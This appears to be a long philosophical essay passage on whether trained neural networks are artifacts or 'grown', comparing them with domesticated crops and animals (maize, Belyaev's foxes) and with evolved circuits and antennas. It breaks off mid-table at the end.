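Amie Thomasson sets a stricter condition, which Güngör quotes in *Artifact Concept Pluralism*. She holds that something belongs to an artifact kind only if it is the product of a "largely successful intention" to make a thing of that kind. To have this intention, the maker needs a substantive concept of what such things are. If other people have made them before, the concept must largely match that of some group of those makers. The maker must also intend to realize the concept by giving the object the relevant features, which may concern function, structure, history or appearance.

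The review network passes, though with some difficulty. People had made language models before, the researchers shared their concept of one, and the network predicted text well enough to count as largely successful. The difficulty is whether the researchers "imposed" its skill at prediction. They imposed the 4,096 units directly, by writing code, but the skill came from a million automatic updates. If such updates could not count as the researchers' way of imposing a feature, no trained network would be a language model, which would be an odd result. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, defends intention-based accounts against a similar worry about goods that machines produce automatically. He argues that the necessary intentions are present in such cases, but not where one would normally look for them.

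The sentiment unit clearly fails Thomasson's requirement that the makers' concept of a thing guide its making. Its makers had concepts of sentiment and of a network's summary, but they got the concept of a sentiment unit from examining the finished network.

This order of events also causes a problem for her theory that Koslicki (2018), in *Artifacts*, raises about by-products in general. People can start making on purpose something that first arose by accident. Today an engineer could add a loss term that rewards one chosen unit for matching each review's star rating. That unit would meet Thomasson's condition, since the engineer would have had the concept beforehand. But Thomasson holds that every artifact is essentially an artifact, and that by-products belong to no artifact kind. She therefore cannot put the accidental unit of 2017 and its deliberate copy in the same kind, even if they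 do the same job in the same way. One could accept this, as with the counterfeit banknote, but for a working part the distinction seems to matter less than what the part does.

### Purposes and acts of creation

Lynne Rudder Baker's account covers only what she calls technical artifacts, which people design or produce for a practical goal. She holds that a proper function is essential to such an artifact, and that this function is the purpose or use its designers or producers intended.

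The review network's proper function, in this sense, is to produce a summary that helps classify texts. The loss measured how well the network predicted characters, but the researchers mainly wanted the summary, and prediction was a means of getting a good one. The objective that engineers write down can thus differ from the purpose they have in mind, even when nothing has gone wrong.

Nobody intended a use for the sentiment unit in particular while the network was being made, so by Baker's criterion it had no proper function and was not an artifact. The researchers later gave it a use by combining it with a cutoff to make a classifier. Baker can treat the classifier as a new thing with a purpose and known makers, even though one of its components had neither. In her view, a new thing can come into existence when an old one enters new circumstances, as when a piece of metal becomes a stop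 sign.

For Simon Evnine, an artifact is essentially the product of a particular act of creation, in which someone successfully carries out an intention to create a certain thing by working in an appropriate way on suitable matter. The essential features of that act are who performs it, with what intention, what kind of act it is, and which underlying movements or actions it consists of. Its date and the particular matter used are not essential. The same act could in principle have taken place a month later, but different people could not have performed it. Evnine does not require an artifact to have a function, which lets him include works of art.

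Choosing the data, writing the code and starting the training run seem to be suitable work on the network's weights, much as kneading and baking are suitable work on dough, so the network qualifies as an artifact. The sentiment unit doesn't, because the researchers intended to make a language model with a useful summary. They would have succeeded just as well if the information about sentiment had been spread over fifty units.

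None of these accounts requires the parts of an artifact to be artifacts too. A wooden table is an artifact even though the knots in its planks are not. Neural networks are unusual in how much they rely on such parts to function.

### Wanting only a low loss

Radford and colleagues at least had a topic in mind, but a developer may only want a model that has a low loss or is generally useful. Is that aim specific enough to count as an intention to make something?

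Juvshik argues in a later paper, *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, that nobody can intend merely to make an artifact, because nothing would then settle whether the attempt had succeeded. Among intentions specific enough to succeed or fail, the broader ones are easier to satisfy. A child who fails to make blueberry pancakes may still have made food, and there are more ways to succeed at making furniture than at making a chair.

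"A language model with a loss below 1.2 bits per character" is well above the limit because it gives an exact test of success. But it doesn't specify anything about the inside of the model, so any weights that score well enough will satisfy it. "A generally useful model" has no exact test, and almost any competent model would pass an inexact one. Success explains less about an object when the intention is easier to satisfy, and in both of these cases the developer can succeed completely while having intended very little of what the model contains.

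A developer might reply that they did intend the network's internal mechanisms, because they wanted whatever mechanisms would lower the loss, and the quotation neurons are among them. This reply nearly satisfies Hilpinen's account of artifacts. The developer intended to produce mechanisms that fit that description, the neurons fit it, and the developer will presumably accept that they do when someone points them out. But a developer can't accept a particular mechanism without knowing about it, so the many mechanisms that researchers have not yet found would not yet be artifacts.

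On Thomasson's account, the reply fails sooner. "Whatever lowers the loss" describes a mechanism only by its effect, not by what it is like, so it is hardly a substantive concept. A homeowner who tells a roofer to do whatever will stop the leak gets the dry house they intended, but the roofer works out the repair. In a training run, no person works out the mechanism.

### Bread, steel and restored landscapes

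Makers have always relied on processes they don't control in detail. A baker mixes flour, water and yeast but doesn't decide where each bubble will form, and a cheesemaker relies heavily on bacteria and mold. Bread and cheese are still clearly artifacts, and a theory that excluded them for this reason would be a bad one. Likewise, we can't deny that a trained network is an artifact just because an automatic procedure set its weights.

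This argument works well for the network as a whole but less well for its mechanisms. A baker knows that yeast gives off gas and that the gas makes bread light, so the baker intends bubbles, though no particular one. Hardened steel is a closer comparison. For centuries, smiths hardened steel by heating it and plunging it into water, without knowing which crystal structure made it hard. They meant to make hard blades, but it would be strange to say they designed the crystals.

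The comparison with steel is also limited, because a language model contains many different mechanisms. A hardened blade has much the same few structures throughout, so explaining a small sample explains most of the blade. But understanding how a model closes quotations doesn't explain how it handles sentiment.

The philosopher Steven Vogel extends the point about bread to everything people make. In *The Nature of Artifacts* (2003), he responds to critics of ecological restoration, among them Eric Katz, who object that a restored landscape is no longer natural because it is an artifact. Vogel thinks Katz ties artifacts too closely to their makers' intentions. He argues that there is always more to an artifact than its maker intended, that some makers intend to let unpredictable things happen, and that building anything means using forces that go beyond the builder.

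Vogel later took this further in a passage that *Knowledge after the End of Nature* (Bektaş, 2019) quotes and builds on. Even when an object turns out exactly as planned, a gap separates the maker's actions from the result, because the maker has to wait for something outside the plan to act. Vogel associates this gap with wildness. The description fits a training run quite literally, since the researchers started a program and then waited a month.

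If Vogel is right that even hammers exceed their makers' intentions, then this trait cannot distinguish grown things from built ones. He accepts this and concludes that all artifacts are in a sense natural. That removes the contrast in "grown, not designed" altogether, which seems hasty. A carpenter does not intend the way a chair creaks but can explain what each leg and joint contributes. In a trained network, the things nobody intended include the parts that perform its task. The chair and the network differ in degree, as Vogel's argument implies, but the difference is large.

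A network is perhaps more like a restored wetland than a chair. The people who restore a wetland want it to run by itself. They choose the site, the water level and the first plants, but not where each reed will grow. They made the wetland on purpose, but they would not claim to have made everything that lives in it.

### When other people accept the result

Makers sometimes fail, and others treat the result as a success anyway. Georgia O'Keeffe considered some of her early paintings failures and tried to destroy them, but museums exhibited one that survived as a painting like any other. Juvshik uses such cases to argue that a group's acceptance can do the work of a successful intention. In *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, he holds that something belongs to an artifact kind only if one of three things is true:

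- it is the successful product of someone's intention to make a thing of that kind
- it is such a product, and a relevant group also accepts it as a thing of that kind
- it is the failed product of such an intention, but a relevant group accepts it as a success

He then widens this to allow the group to accept the product as something other than what the maker intended. For example, the makers of the figure-eight, a metal climbing device, meant it for descending a rope, but climbers also adopted it for securing a partner.

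Researchers have accepted the sentiment unit as a sentiment unit, but under the account in *On the Social Nature of Artifacts*, that acceptance does not make it an artifact. Acceptance can rescue a failed attempt to make something or redirect a successful one, but the object must still be the result of that attempt. In 2017 the result was the network, not the sentiment unit, and the paper explicitly excludes unintended by-products such as sawdust.

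In his earlier paper, Juvshik describes another route, which he calls appropriation. Someone who finds driftwood on a beach can make it a wine rack without carving it, by taking it home and using it as one. Just thinking of it as a wine rack is not enough, and it helps if the rest of the household also treats it as one. The object must also be able to do the job, so nobody can appropriate a branch as an engine. Juvshik explains the glue on sticky notes in a similar way. Spencer Silver was trying to make a strong industrial adhesive and got a weak one, and about ten years later Art Fry had the idea of putting it on paper.

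By this standard, the unit became an artifact when the researchers fitted a cutoff to it and began using it to sort reviews. Güngör objects with the example of a footpath that walkers wore into the ground a thousand years ago. Juvshik would have to say that it became a path only when somebody adopted it as one, but no archaeologist would date it to the day of its discovery. Likewise, the sentiment unit tracked opinions and influenced the network's predictions before anyone knew it was there.

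Both of them can be right if they are talking about different things. A mechanism existed by the end of training, and a tool for sorting reviews came into existence when people started using that mechanism. The tool, unlike the mechanism, needed someone's approval to exist. Interpretability researchers can therefore turn mechanisms into artifacts one at a time by appropriating them, but they can't do this with mechanisms that nobody has found.

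Barrett, Laurence and Margolis (2008), in *Artifacts and Original Intent*, studied how far people let acceptance of a new use override a maker's purpose. They told short stories to university students in Britain and to adults among the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon who live by hunting and gardening. In one story, a man weaves an object out of string for catching fish. The river carries it off, and another man finds it and hangs it between two trees to rest in. In some versions, the finder's whole community uses such objects this way. Asked whether the object was a fishing net or a hammock, both groups tended to go by the maker's purpose, even when the new use was a community's custom. This counts somewhat against Juvshik, who says that a theory of artifacts should respect ordinary practice. It is not decisive, because the participants had to pick one answer and could not say that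 the object was both.

### Koslicki's doubts

All four of the original accounts depend on what makers intend, and Koslicki thinks they rely on intentions too much. She imagines that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people who were hard of hearing. If his intention determined what it was, every telephone since would be a hearing aid, and it seems more reasonable to say that users changed what it was. Relying on intentions can also make it too easy to turn one thing into another. Some of these philosophers accept that a broken thermometer is a thermometer, and that an artist can make a sculpture just by selecting an existing object. Koslicki asks what then prevents her from turning a pen into a broken thermometer by deciding that it is one.

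Her objections apply to the review network, but they mainly concern what kind of artifact it is. The researchers wanted to use it to classify texts. If everyone else had used it to write fake reviews, there would be a case for calling it a review generator, but it would still have been an artifact.

Koslicki also objects that accounts based on intention fail to classify many things, including sawdust, pollution and accidental trails, which are neither artifacts nor members of any recognized natural kind. She asks whether such things have a nature of their own and what determines it, and she does not think anyone has a satisfactory answer. The quotation neurons raise the same problem, because nobody had them in mind, but they are awkward to call natural when they arose from people's choices about data and training.

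Philosophers have responded to this gap in different ways. Dan Sperber would give up "artifact" as a theoretical term. Güngör would keep several concepts of an artifact for different kinds of inquiry. One concept could group objects by their maker's intention, which suits works of art, and another by shape, as archaeologists often do when they don't know what a find was for. Güngör requires only that an artifact depend on minds in some way, and he argues that unplanned paths and villages qualify. A mechanism that training extracted from 82 million human opinions would seem to qualify too.

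That would make the sentiment unit an artifact, but in a weaker sense than the network. An archaeologist can use an unplanned path to learn where people walked, but there is no plan to recover and nobody to ask what a particular bend was for. Similarly, we can learn something about reviews and training from the sentiment unit, but we can learn almost nothing about how it works from its makers' intentions.

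The distinction between the network and its mechanisms therefore holds against most of the objections. The network is an artifact on Hilpinen's, Thomasson's, Baker's and Evnine's accounts, and neither its automatic training nor Koslicki's doubts give a good reason to deny it. A mechanism inside it is an artifact only if its makers had a suitable description of it in advance, if someone later puts it to use, or if we accept the weaker sense of "artifact". Most mechanisms in a large model meet neither of the first two conditions.

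## Domesticated plants and animals as things both made and grown

Unlike bread and steel, domesticated plants and animals grow. People have also altered them, some so much that they cannot survive without human help. Amodei compares a language model to a plant whose gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis. Farmers and breeders have done something closer to training, because they changed the species itself over many generations.

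### Seedless grapes

A grape's biological function is to spread the vine, which happens when an animal eats the fruit and drops the seeds somewhere else. Its cultural function is to be eaten or made into wine. A seedless grape seems to have lost the biological function and kept only the cultural one, which would make it as much an artifact as a manufactured tool.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber disagrees, arguing in *Seedless Grapes* (2007) that domesticated species have biological, cultural and artifactual functions all at once. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his argument, the seedless fruit still attracts an eater who then spreads the plant, but the eater is now a person who propagates the vine without seeds, for example from cuttings. The grape therefore performs its biological function by pleasing people, which it does by being the sort of fruit that animals like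 to eat.

A vine does much of its own copying, because a cutting puts out its own roots and leaves. Manufacturers also make more copies of a chair that sells well, but they have to build each one. Because of this difference, this account of biological function doesn't have to extend to everything popular.

Sperber treats the grape as one case of what the encyclopedia calls the continuum problem, which is that things can meet the standard conditions for an artifact to different degrees. A stone used as a hammer loses a few fragments at the first blow and soon wears into a ball, but no particular blow turns it into a modified object. Domesticated species blur the condition of purpose in the same way, because their natural and cultural functions coincide. Sperber concludes that "artifact" is not a useful scientific category and that the social sciences can do without it.

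The Argentine philosopher Diego Parente, in *El estatuto de los bioartefactos* (2014), quotes Sperber's claim that computers, robots and software "are no more prototypical artifacts than cannabis and dogs." Parente thinks this goes too far. Sperber's main idea is that people and domesticated species evolved together to their mutual benefit, and Parente replies that this is true of too many things to be informative. It does not distinguish a toad that children catch for an experiment from a Holstein cow, even though people bred the cow's ancestors for generations and did nothing to the toad's.

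Parente also notes that grapes can become seedless without human help, when the embryo in the seed starts to form and then dies early. A spontaneous seedless grape may look just like a cultivated one, but he maintains that the two differ because their histories do. This is the historical answer to the puzzle of two addition networks with identical weights, and it has the same drawback, because nobody can tell which history a grape has by looking at it.

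Sperber is right that no sharp line separates artifacts from everything else, but that doesn't make the word useless, since many respectable scientific categories have blurred edges. Whether to keep it depends on what people need it for. One use is helping investigators judge when it is worth asking a thing's makers how it works, and a rough distinction is enough for that.

### From teosinte to maize

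About 9,000 years ago, farmers in Mexico began collecting the seeds of a wild grass called teosinte. *Genetic, evolutionary and plant breeding insights from the domestication of maize* (Hake and Ross-Ibarra, 2015) describes how teosinte became maize. A teosinte ear has two rows of kernels, each inside a casing hardened with silica and lignin, the substance that stiffens wood. Ripe kernels fall off the plant, and the casing protects them if an animal eats them. A maize ear has 20 rows or more, and its kernels have no hard casing and stay on the cob. They are typically about ten times as large as teosinte's, according to *Maize Endosperm Development*. Teosinte's long side branches became short in maize but kept their leaves, which now wrap the ear as a husk and keep out birds and insects.

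These changes made the plant better food and left it dependent on people to take the kernels off the cob and sow them. Cobs from archaeological sites suggest that the major changes in shape had happened by 6,500 years ago, so they took up to 2,500 years.

The geneticist George Beadle estimated how many genes account for the difference between maize and teosinte by crossing the two and then breeding the hybrids with one another. For any one gene, a second-generation plant has a one in four chance of getting the maize version from both parents. If five independent genes made the difference, about one plant in 1,024 (4^5) would get the maize version of all five from both parents. From the share of plants that resembled either maize or teosinte, Beadle argued that as few as five places in the genome might explain much of the difference.

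Later researchers traced some of these places to single genes. One of them, *teosinte branched1*, accounts for the shorter branches, and the change is in a distant stretch of DNA that regulates the gene. Another, *teosinte glume architecture1*, controls the casing, and its protein probably changed. But a comparison of complete genomes found nearly 500 regions that show signs of selection during domestication, some of which contain no genes.

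Farmers 9,000 years ago acted on the branches, casings and kernels they could see. This changed regulatory sequences in the plants' DNA, which the farmers couldn't have intended because they didn't know DNA existed. Engineers similarly don't intend the specific change that training makes to a weight, although they can look up the weight afterward.

### How much did anyone intend?

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin distinguished two ways in which people change a breed. In methodical selection, a breeder chooses parents to produce a particular change. In unconscious selection, people keep and breed from their best animals or plants, and the breed changes although nobody meant it to. Darwin's example is a man who wants good pointers, so he gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those. He chooses the dogs deliberately, but he has no wish to alter the breed and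 is unaware that his choices will do so over time.

Darwin also mentions two flocks of Leicester sheep, whose owners had bred them from the same original stock for over fifty years without mixing in any other. Neither owner set out to create a new variety, but the flocks came to look like different varieties.

In Eat This Podcast's *A Fresh Look at Domestication* (2025), the archaeologist Robert Spengler argues that people have bred plants deliberately only for the last few hundred years, and that before then they had no concept of changing a species over time. In his account, they weeded, sowed and kept grazing animals away, and the plants evolved in response. He says many early changes did not require farmers to prefer one plant to another.

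Spengler's main evidence comes from wheat and barley. In the wild plants, the small stem that holds each seed shatters when the seed is ripe and scatters the seeds, but in the domesticated plants it stays intact. Sickle blades become common at archaeological sites in the Fertile Crescent only after the tough stem had become universal. This counts against the traditional explanation, that people harvested with sickles, lost the seeds that fell and replanted the ones that held on. People who gather wild grain often beat the seeds into a basket, which is easier when the stem shatters. Spengler therefore thinks the first great change in these crops was probably a nuisance, and that people invented sickles to cope with it.

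The order of events is good evidence against the sickle theory. Spengler's own, more speculative explanation is that plants protected from grazing put less into defense and more into growth, that larger plants bore larger seeds, and that the stems became too thick to shatter. He also defines domestication as any evolution that people cause, including that of weeds and household cockroaches, which makes unintended cases easier to find. Many of his colleagues would count only changes that benefit people.

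Parente takes a middle position that probably suits maize better. Early farmers could tell a good result from a bad one and repeat what had led to it, without having the final plant in mind. Someone grinding teosinte would have noticed a softer casing, but is much less likely to have pictured a cob with 20 rows and worked toward it.

### Foxes bred only for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in methodical selection for tameness alone. Lyudmila Trut, who led the research after him, describes it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most from a fur farm in Estonia, and bred only their tamest descendants. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand and tried to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the researchers put the foxes that fled or bit into the lowest class, those that tolerated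 handling into the middle one, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people into the top one. In the years before Trut wrote, they typically let no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed.

The researchers did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any increase in tameness would be inherited. By the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human company that they had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite." This class contained 18 percent of pups in the tenth generation, 35 percent in the twentieth and 70 to 80 percent by the late 1990s. The experiment had reached 58 generations by early 2017, according to Trut in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

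Other traits appeared that nobody had selected. From the eighth to tenth generations, some foxes had white patches, including a star on the face. Floppy ears and rolled tails followed, and after 15 to 20 generations there were foxes with shorter legs and tails or misaligned jaws. Many domesticated mammals share such traits, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev had predicted this. He thought selecting for tameness meant selecting genes that regulate hormones and brain chemistry, and that changes in these genes would affect the development of the whole body. In support of this, Trut reports that ordinary fox pups first show fear at six weeks, while the selected pups first show it at nine weeks or later and have a later rise in stress hormones.

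The experiment became the standard demonstration that selecting for one trait can bring a set of others with it. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, showed that the usual account omits where the foxes came from. The foxes' ancestors were farm foxes from Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred them since the 1880s for their fur and, in effect, for the ability to live and breed in captivity. A dealer supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Canadian photographs from before Belyaev's experiment show foxes crowding around a man feeding them, and an adult with white patches and one floppy ear. Canadian breeders had deliberately selected for white patches.

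Lord and colleagues also collected published figures on how common the traits were:

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes | Recorded earlier in Canada? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

Floppy ears, which appear in nearly every retelling, were very rare and hardly more common in the tame foxes than in the unselected ones. White patches were twelve times as common in the tame foxes, but selection for tameness may not have been the cause, because both populations descended from few animals and a trait can spread in a small population by chance. No one had shown that, among the selected foxes, the tamer ones were more likely to have the patches.

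In 1999 Trut wrote that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes, and that some of the new traits also occurred on commercial farms, though at most a tenth as often. Belyaev's hypothesis could therefore still be true despite the foxes' Canadian origins, since selection for tameness could have made existing traits more common. But those origins do refute the story that the traits arose from nothing in ten generations. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply to Lord and colleagues, accepts some of their points about the foxes' origins but objects that their criteria for a domestication trait are so strict that they exclude features most domesticated species share. Zeder (2020) also disputed Lord and colleagues' evaluation in *Straw Foxes*.

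A later study of skulls suggests that farming changed the foxes more than the experiment did. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, compared 73 skulls from tame foxes, unselected farm foxes and wild foxes from the region where the farm stock originated. Wild foxes differed in skull shape from either farmed group roughly three times as much as the two farmed groups differed from each other. Wild foxes also had about 7 percent more room for the brain, relative to skull size. The comparison can't separate inherited changes from the effects of growing up in a cage, but it shows that the unselected foxes were a poor substitute for wild ones.

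Keeping wild animals in captivity can select severely among them, even if nobody chooses which ones breed. When Trut's group tried to domesticate river otters, only 8 of the 50 they had caught contributed to the next generation.

### Aristotle's bed, biofacts and bioartifacts

In the *Physics*, Aristotle contrasts made things with natural things, which have their source of change within themselves. He borrows an example from the sophist Antiphon, who said that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the result would be wood and not another bed, since what the carpenter added cannot grow.

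Maize does not fit this contrast. A kernel in moist soil grows into a plant on its own, so it is natural by Aristotle's test. But the plant is maize rather than teosinte, and it grows with the soft casings and many rows that people brought about, whether or not they intended to.

The German philosopher Nicole Karafyllis calls such cases "biofacts", living things that people deliberately bring about but that exist through growth. Her categories range from organisms that people use without altering, through reshaped and genetically reproduced ones, to genetically modified ones. She introduced the term in the early 2000s to challenge the habit of assigning all living things to nature, and to ask whether growth reliably distinguishes nature from technology.

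Parente prefers "bioartifact" and sets narrower conditions. The organism must be able to produce and maintain itself, and people must have repeatedly selected its ancestors for some purpose. It must also have both a biological function and one that people intended. The Holstein cow meets these conditions, but the captured toad does not. Medicinal leeches are in between, because pharmacies once sold them and people bred them under controlled conditions but never domesticated them. A lineage can also gain or lose the status. If a variety of toad cured a disease and people bred it for that, its descendants would become bioartifacts.

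Parente explains why Hilpinen's account of artifacts fails for domesticated organisms. The account requires a maker who accepts the finished object as what they intended, but wheat took centuries of choices by anonymous people, hardly any of whom saw the outcome. Parente considers it arbitrary to save the account by restricting it to genetically modified organisms, whose makers have far more control. In his view, the Neolithic farmer and the genetic engineer both intervene at certain points in a process that was already running, and neither creates life.

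### Comparing a network with a crop

A trained network may share the features that make the categories of biofact and bioartifact useful, although it belongs to neither because it is not alive.

People set the conditions in both cases. Farmers clear land and sow seeds, and engineers choose the data, architecture and step size. Engineers have much tighter control, since they can stop a training run, return to an earlier version and continue with different data. But the conditions can still have effects that no one intended. Weight decay, a routine setting, mattered as much for the addition network as cages did for the foxes, because it led the network to stop memorizing.

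Both breeders and engineers select by results. Belyaev's team scored how foxes behaved toward a human hand, and a training objective scores a network's outputs, so neither directly rewards any particular inner mechanism. Gradient descent adjusts one network instead of choosing among many, but developers also select as breeders do when they try several training recipes and keep the one that tests best. In Darwin's terms, they select methodically for test scores and unconsciously for anything else that comes with a high score.

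Unselected side effects are common in networks too, but "unselected" can mean either that nobody planned them or that selection didn't favor them. The sentiment unit was unplanned, but it probably helped the network predict text, so the objective favored it indirectly. White patches, as far as anyone knows, do nothing to make a fox tamer. They are more like the repetitive loops that small K2-Horizon models fell into after extensive training on long tasks.

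The dispute over the foxes suggests checking whether a network already had a trait before crediting that trait to a stage of training. Lord and colleagues needed old photographs and books about the fur trade to do this for foxes. Developers who save copies of a network during training can test an earlier copy instead, as Nanda and colleagues did when they traced the addition circuit back to a point before it showed in test results.

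Inheritance works differently in animals and neural networks. Trut's team avoided training the foxes because what a fox learns during its life does not enter its genes. By contrast, when developers fine-tune a model, the new version starts from the old one's trained weights and so begins with everything the old one had learned. Developers can also merge several specialized models by averaging their weights, which has no counterpart in animals.

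Trained networks differ even more from domesticated plants and animals in how they are copied. A maize plant's offspring are never exactly like it, because each kernel combines genes from two parents. A cutting from a seedless grapevine has the same genes as the original vine, apart from chance mutations, but it still has to grow, and its branches will not match the original's. Copying a network reproduces its fully grown structure exactly. Unlike two foxes, two copies of a network therefore have the same mechanisms, and what researchers discover about one is true of the other.

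Engineers can also edit a finished network. A breeder who dislikes white patches has to start with the next generation, and a genetic engineer must usually wait for an altered organism to develop, but someone with access to a network can change any weight and run the result immediately. Amodei describes a version of Anthropic's model Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations after researchers strengthened its internal signal for the bridge. It is hard to know what to change, however. Researchers had to find that signal first, and Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

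The comparison fails completely on self-maintenance. A fox digests food and heals its wounds, and a maize plant builds all its own cells, though it depends on farmers. A network's weights stay the same until something outside changes them. If a faulty disk corrupts some of them, the network can't repair the damage, so someone has to restore the file from a backup.

### Does a network grow itself?

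Networks don't maintain themselves, which leads to the strongest objection to calling them grown: the source of their change is outside them. A maize kernel contains what it needs to turn water, air and light into a plant, but a network's weights change only when a separate program runs gradient descent, computing each change and writing it into the file. If that program stops, the network stops changing. By Aristotle's test, a network would therefore count as made, like a bed, rather than grown.

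Treating the network and the training program as one system with an internal source of change doesn't show that the network is grown. By the same reasoning, a bed would count as grown, because a carpenter and a half-finished bed could also be treated as one system.

People sow and tend maize, but the plant then does its own growing. A network gets a different kind of help, because an outside program makes every change to it. This difference weakens another reply, which is that maize also needs outside help.

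A better reply is that each change depends on the network's current state. Even in the one-weight example, the size of every step depended on the weight's current value. In the modular addition networks that He and colleagues studied, the frequency that started out stronger and better aligned in each neuron outgrew the others. The training program has no instruction to prefer that frequency, and it would have favored a different one if the network had started differently. Gradient descent lowers a score without a target shape for the network, whereas a potter can push clay toward a shape they have in mind.

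A network can fairly be called "grown" in the sense that a crystal is. A crystal has no metabolism and only gains material from its surroundings, in a pattern that its existing surface helps to determine. Neither grows in the biological sense. A canyon's existing channel similarly determines where water cuts next, and hardly anyone would say that the canyon grows itself. "Grown" is misleading if it suggests that a network, like a seed, would develop by itself if left alone.

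AI systems increasingly write the code that trains their successors, but the source of change remains outside the weights being trained, which change only when the training program changes them. A model that writes such a program is acting as an engineer. Aristotle's example of a doctor who cures himself is similar. The doctor is both healer and patient, but he recovers because he happens to know medicine, which being a patient did not teach him.

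Parente argues that the more control makers have over something, the more it is an artifact. By this standard, the phrase "grown, not designed" describes a trained network's structure well but its training process badly. Engineers have more control over the process than any breeder ever had, because they wrote the program that makes every change, but they have much less control over the structure that results.

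### What the word leaves out

Words like "natural" can have practical effects even when the distinction behind them is weak. The anthropologist Daniel Miller, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees little point in systematically dividing the world into natural and artificial things, except where the label itself has consequences. His example is a shop labeling a product natural merely because the manufacturer left out one ingredient, such as a chemical dye. Calling a neural network "grown" can also have consequences, because the word can hide the work people put into the network and their responsibility for what it does.

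The charge about work has some merit. Amodei lists the conditions that developers set, including the broad type of data, and writes that a model's mechanisms "emerge organically from these ingredients." The people who wrote the text appear in this account only as part of the data. The sentiment unit developed through training on about 82 million customer reviews, and researchers found it using labels that other people had attached to sentences. A gardening metaphor easily leaves such people out because no one has to produce the sunlight that plants need.

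One can answer that growing things takes work, and that the metaphor hides labor only from people who overlook the work of farming. This is a reasonable defense of the metaphor, but not of every use of it. Amodei's sentence could have mentioned the people who wrote and labeled the data without losing anything.

The charge about responsibility is more serious. People are responsible for much that they grow, even though "it grew that way" sounds like a better excuse for a model's harm than "we didn't design it to do that." The owner of a dog that bites a child is still to blame even though nobody designed the dog's temper. Someone who breeds dogs for aggression is more to blame, even without knowing which genes are involved. AI developers are in quite a similar position, since they choose which behavior to reward in training and decide whether to release the model.

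Amodei argues that because nobody designed the mechanisms, developers have a duty to find out what they are. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to remain ignorant of how such powerful systems work. In 2025 he favored legally requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, but he thought it too early to require them to examine their models' inner workings, because the methods were undeveloped. Someone who accepts the metaphor of growth could still think that companies should have to wait to sell a model until they can inspect it.

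Active wording can also mislead. Spengler told Eat This Podcast that the phrase "they domesticated this" has biased research because it makes people assume a plan. For a long time, archaeologists could hardly imagine that an early change in wheat might have been unwelcome. Saying that a company designed a model's flattery or errors can likewise suggest that it planned them. Writing "the company grew this model" avoids that suggestion and, unlike "the model grew," still names the company.

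## Evolved circuits and antennas, and whether gradient descent is a designer

Engineers have also applied selection to nonliving objects. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) quotes a 1991 prediction by Hugo de Garis. He expected evolutionary algorithms, which vary candidate solutions at random and build on the better ones, to lead to "electronic circuits being 'grown' in special hardware." Within fifteen years, such algorithms had produced a working circuit and antenna that no engineer had drawn.

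### A circuit that tells two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) wanted a circuit that would distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire, and confined the circuit to a corner of 100 cells. Each cell combines signals from its neighbors by a simple logical rule, and a string of 1,800 bits sets all the rules and connections.

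The task would have been easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided none. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat. Many people thought 100 such cells could not do the task.

Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The other 49 came from parents that the program picked at random, with better odds for higher scores. Most combined pieces of two parents, and each had two or three random bit changes on average.

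The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied the input to the output. By generation 2,800 the only defect was rapid flickering during one tone, and after about 4,100 generations Thompson could see no errors on an oscilloscope. He let the program run to generation 5,000. The experiment took two to three weeks, and he worked on something else while it ran.

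To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program fix one cell after another at a constant output and undo the change if performance suffered. Only 32 cells were necessary. Several of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of them disrupted the circuit badly, although no neighboring cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells affect their neighbors through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later analysis explained much of the circuit but could not identify the physical effect that its timing depended on.

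The circuit had also adapted to the conditions of the experiment. It worked perfectly within about 5°C of 31°C, the range in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output flickered for one of the tones. The winning string's score fell by about 7 percent when he loaded it into another region of the same chip. Another string from the final generation came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

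Hand-made circuits can be just as sensitive to differences between chips. Whitley and colleagues wired an oscillator by hand, without a clock, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. A clocked digital design hides such differences because it waits for every cell to settle before using the result. The chip Thompson used went out of production soon after his experiment, and manufacturers kept the wiring formats of later chips secret, which delayed this research for years. Whitley and colleagues resumed it on a chip whose format others had reverse-engineered, but they evolved only simpler circuits than Thompson's.

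### An antenna for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, or ST5, launched three satellites in March 2006, each about half a meter across. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for them that had to meet these requirements:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
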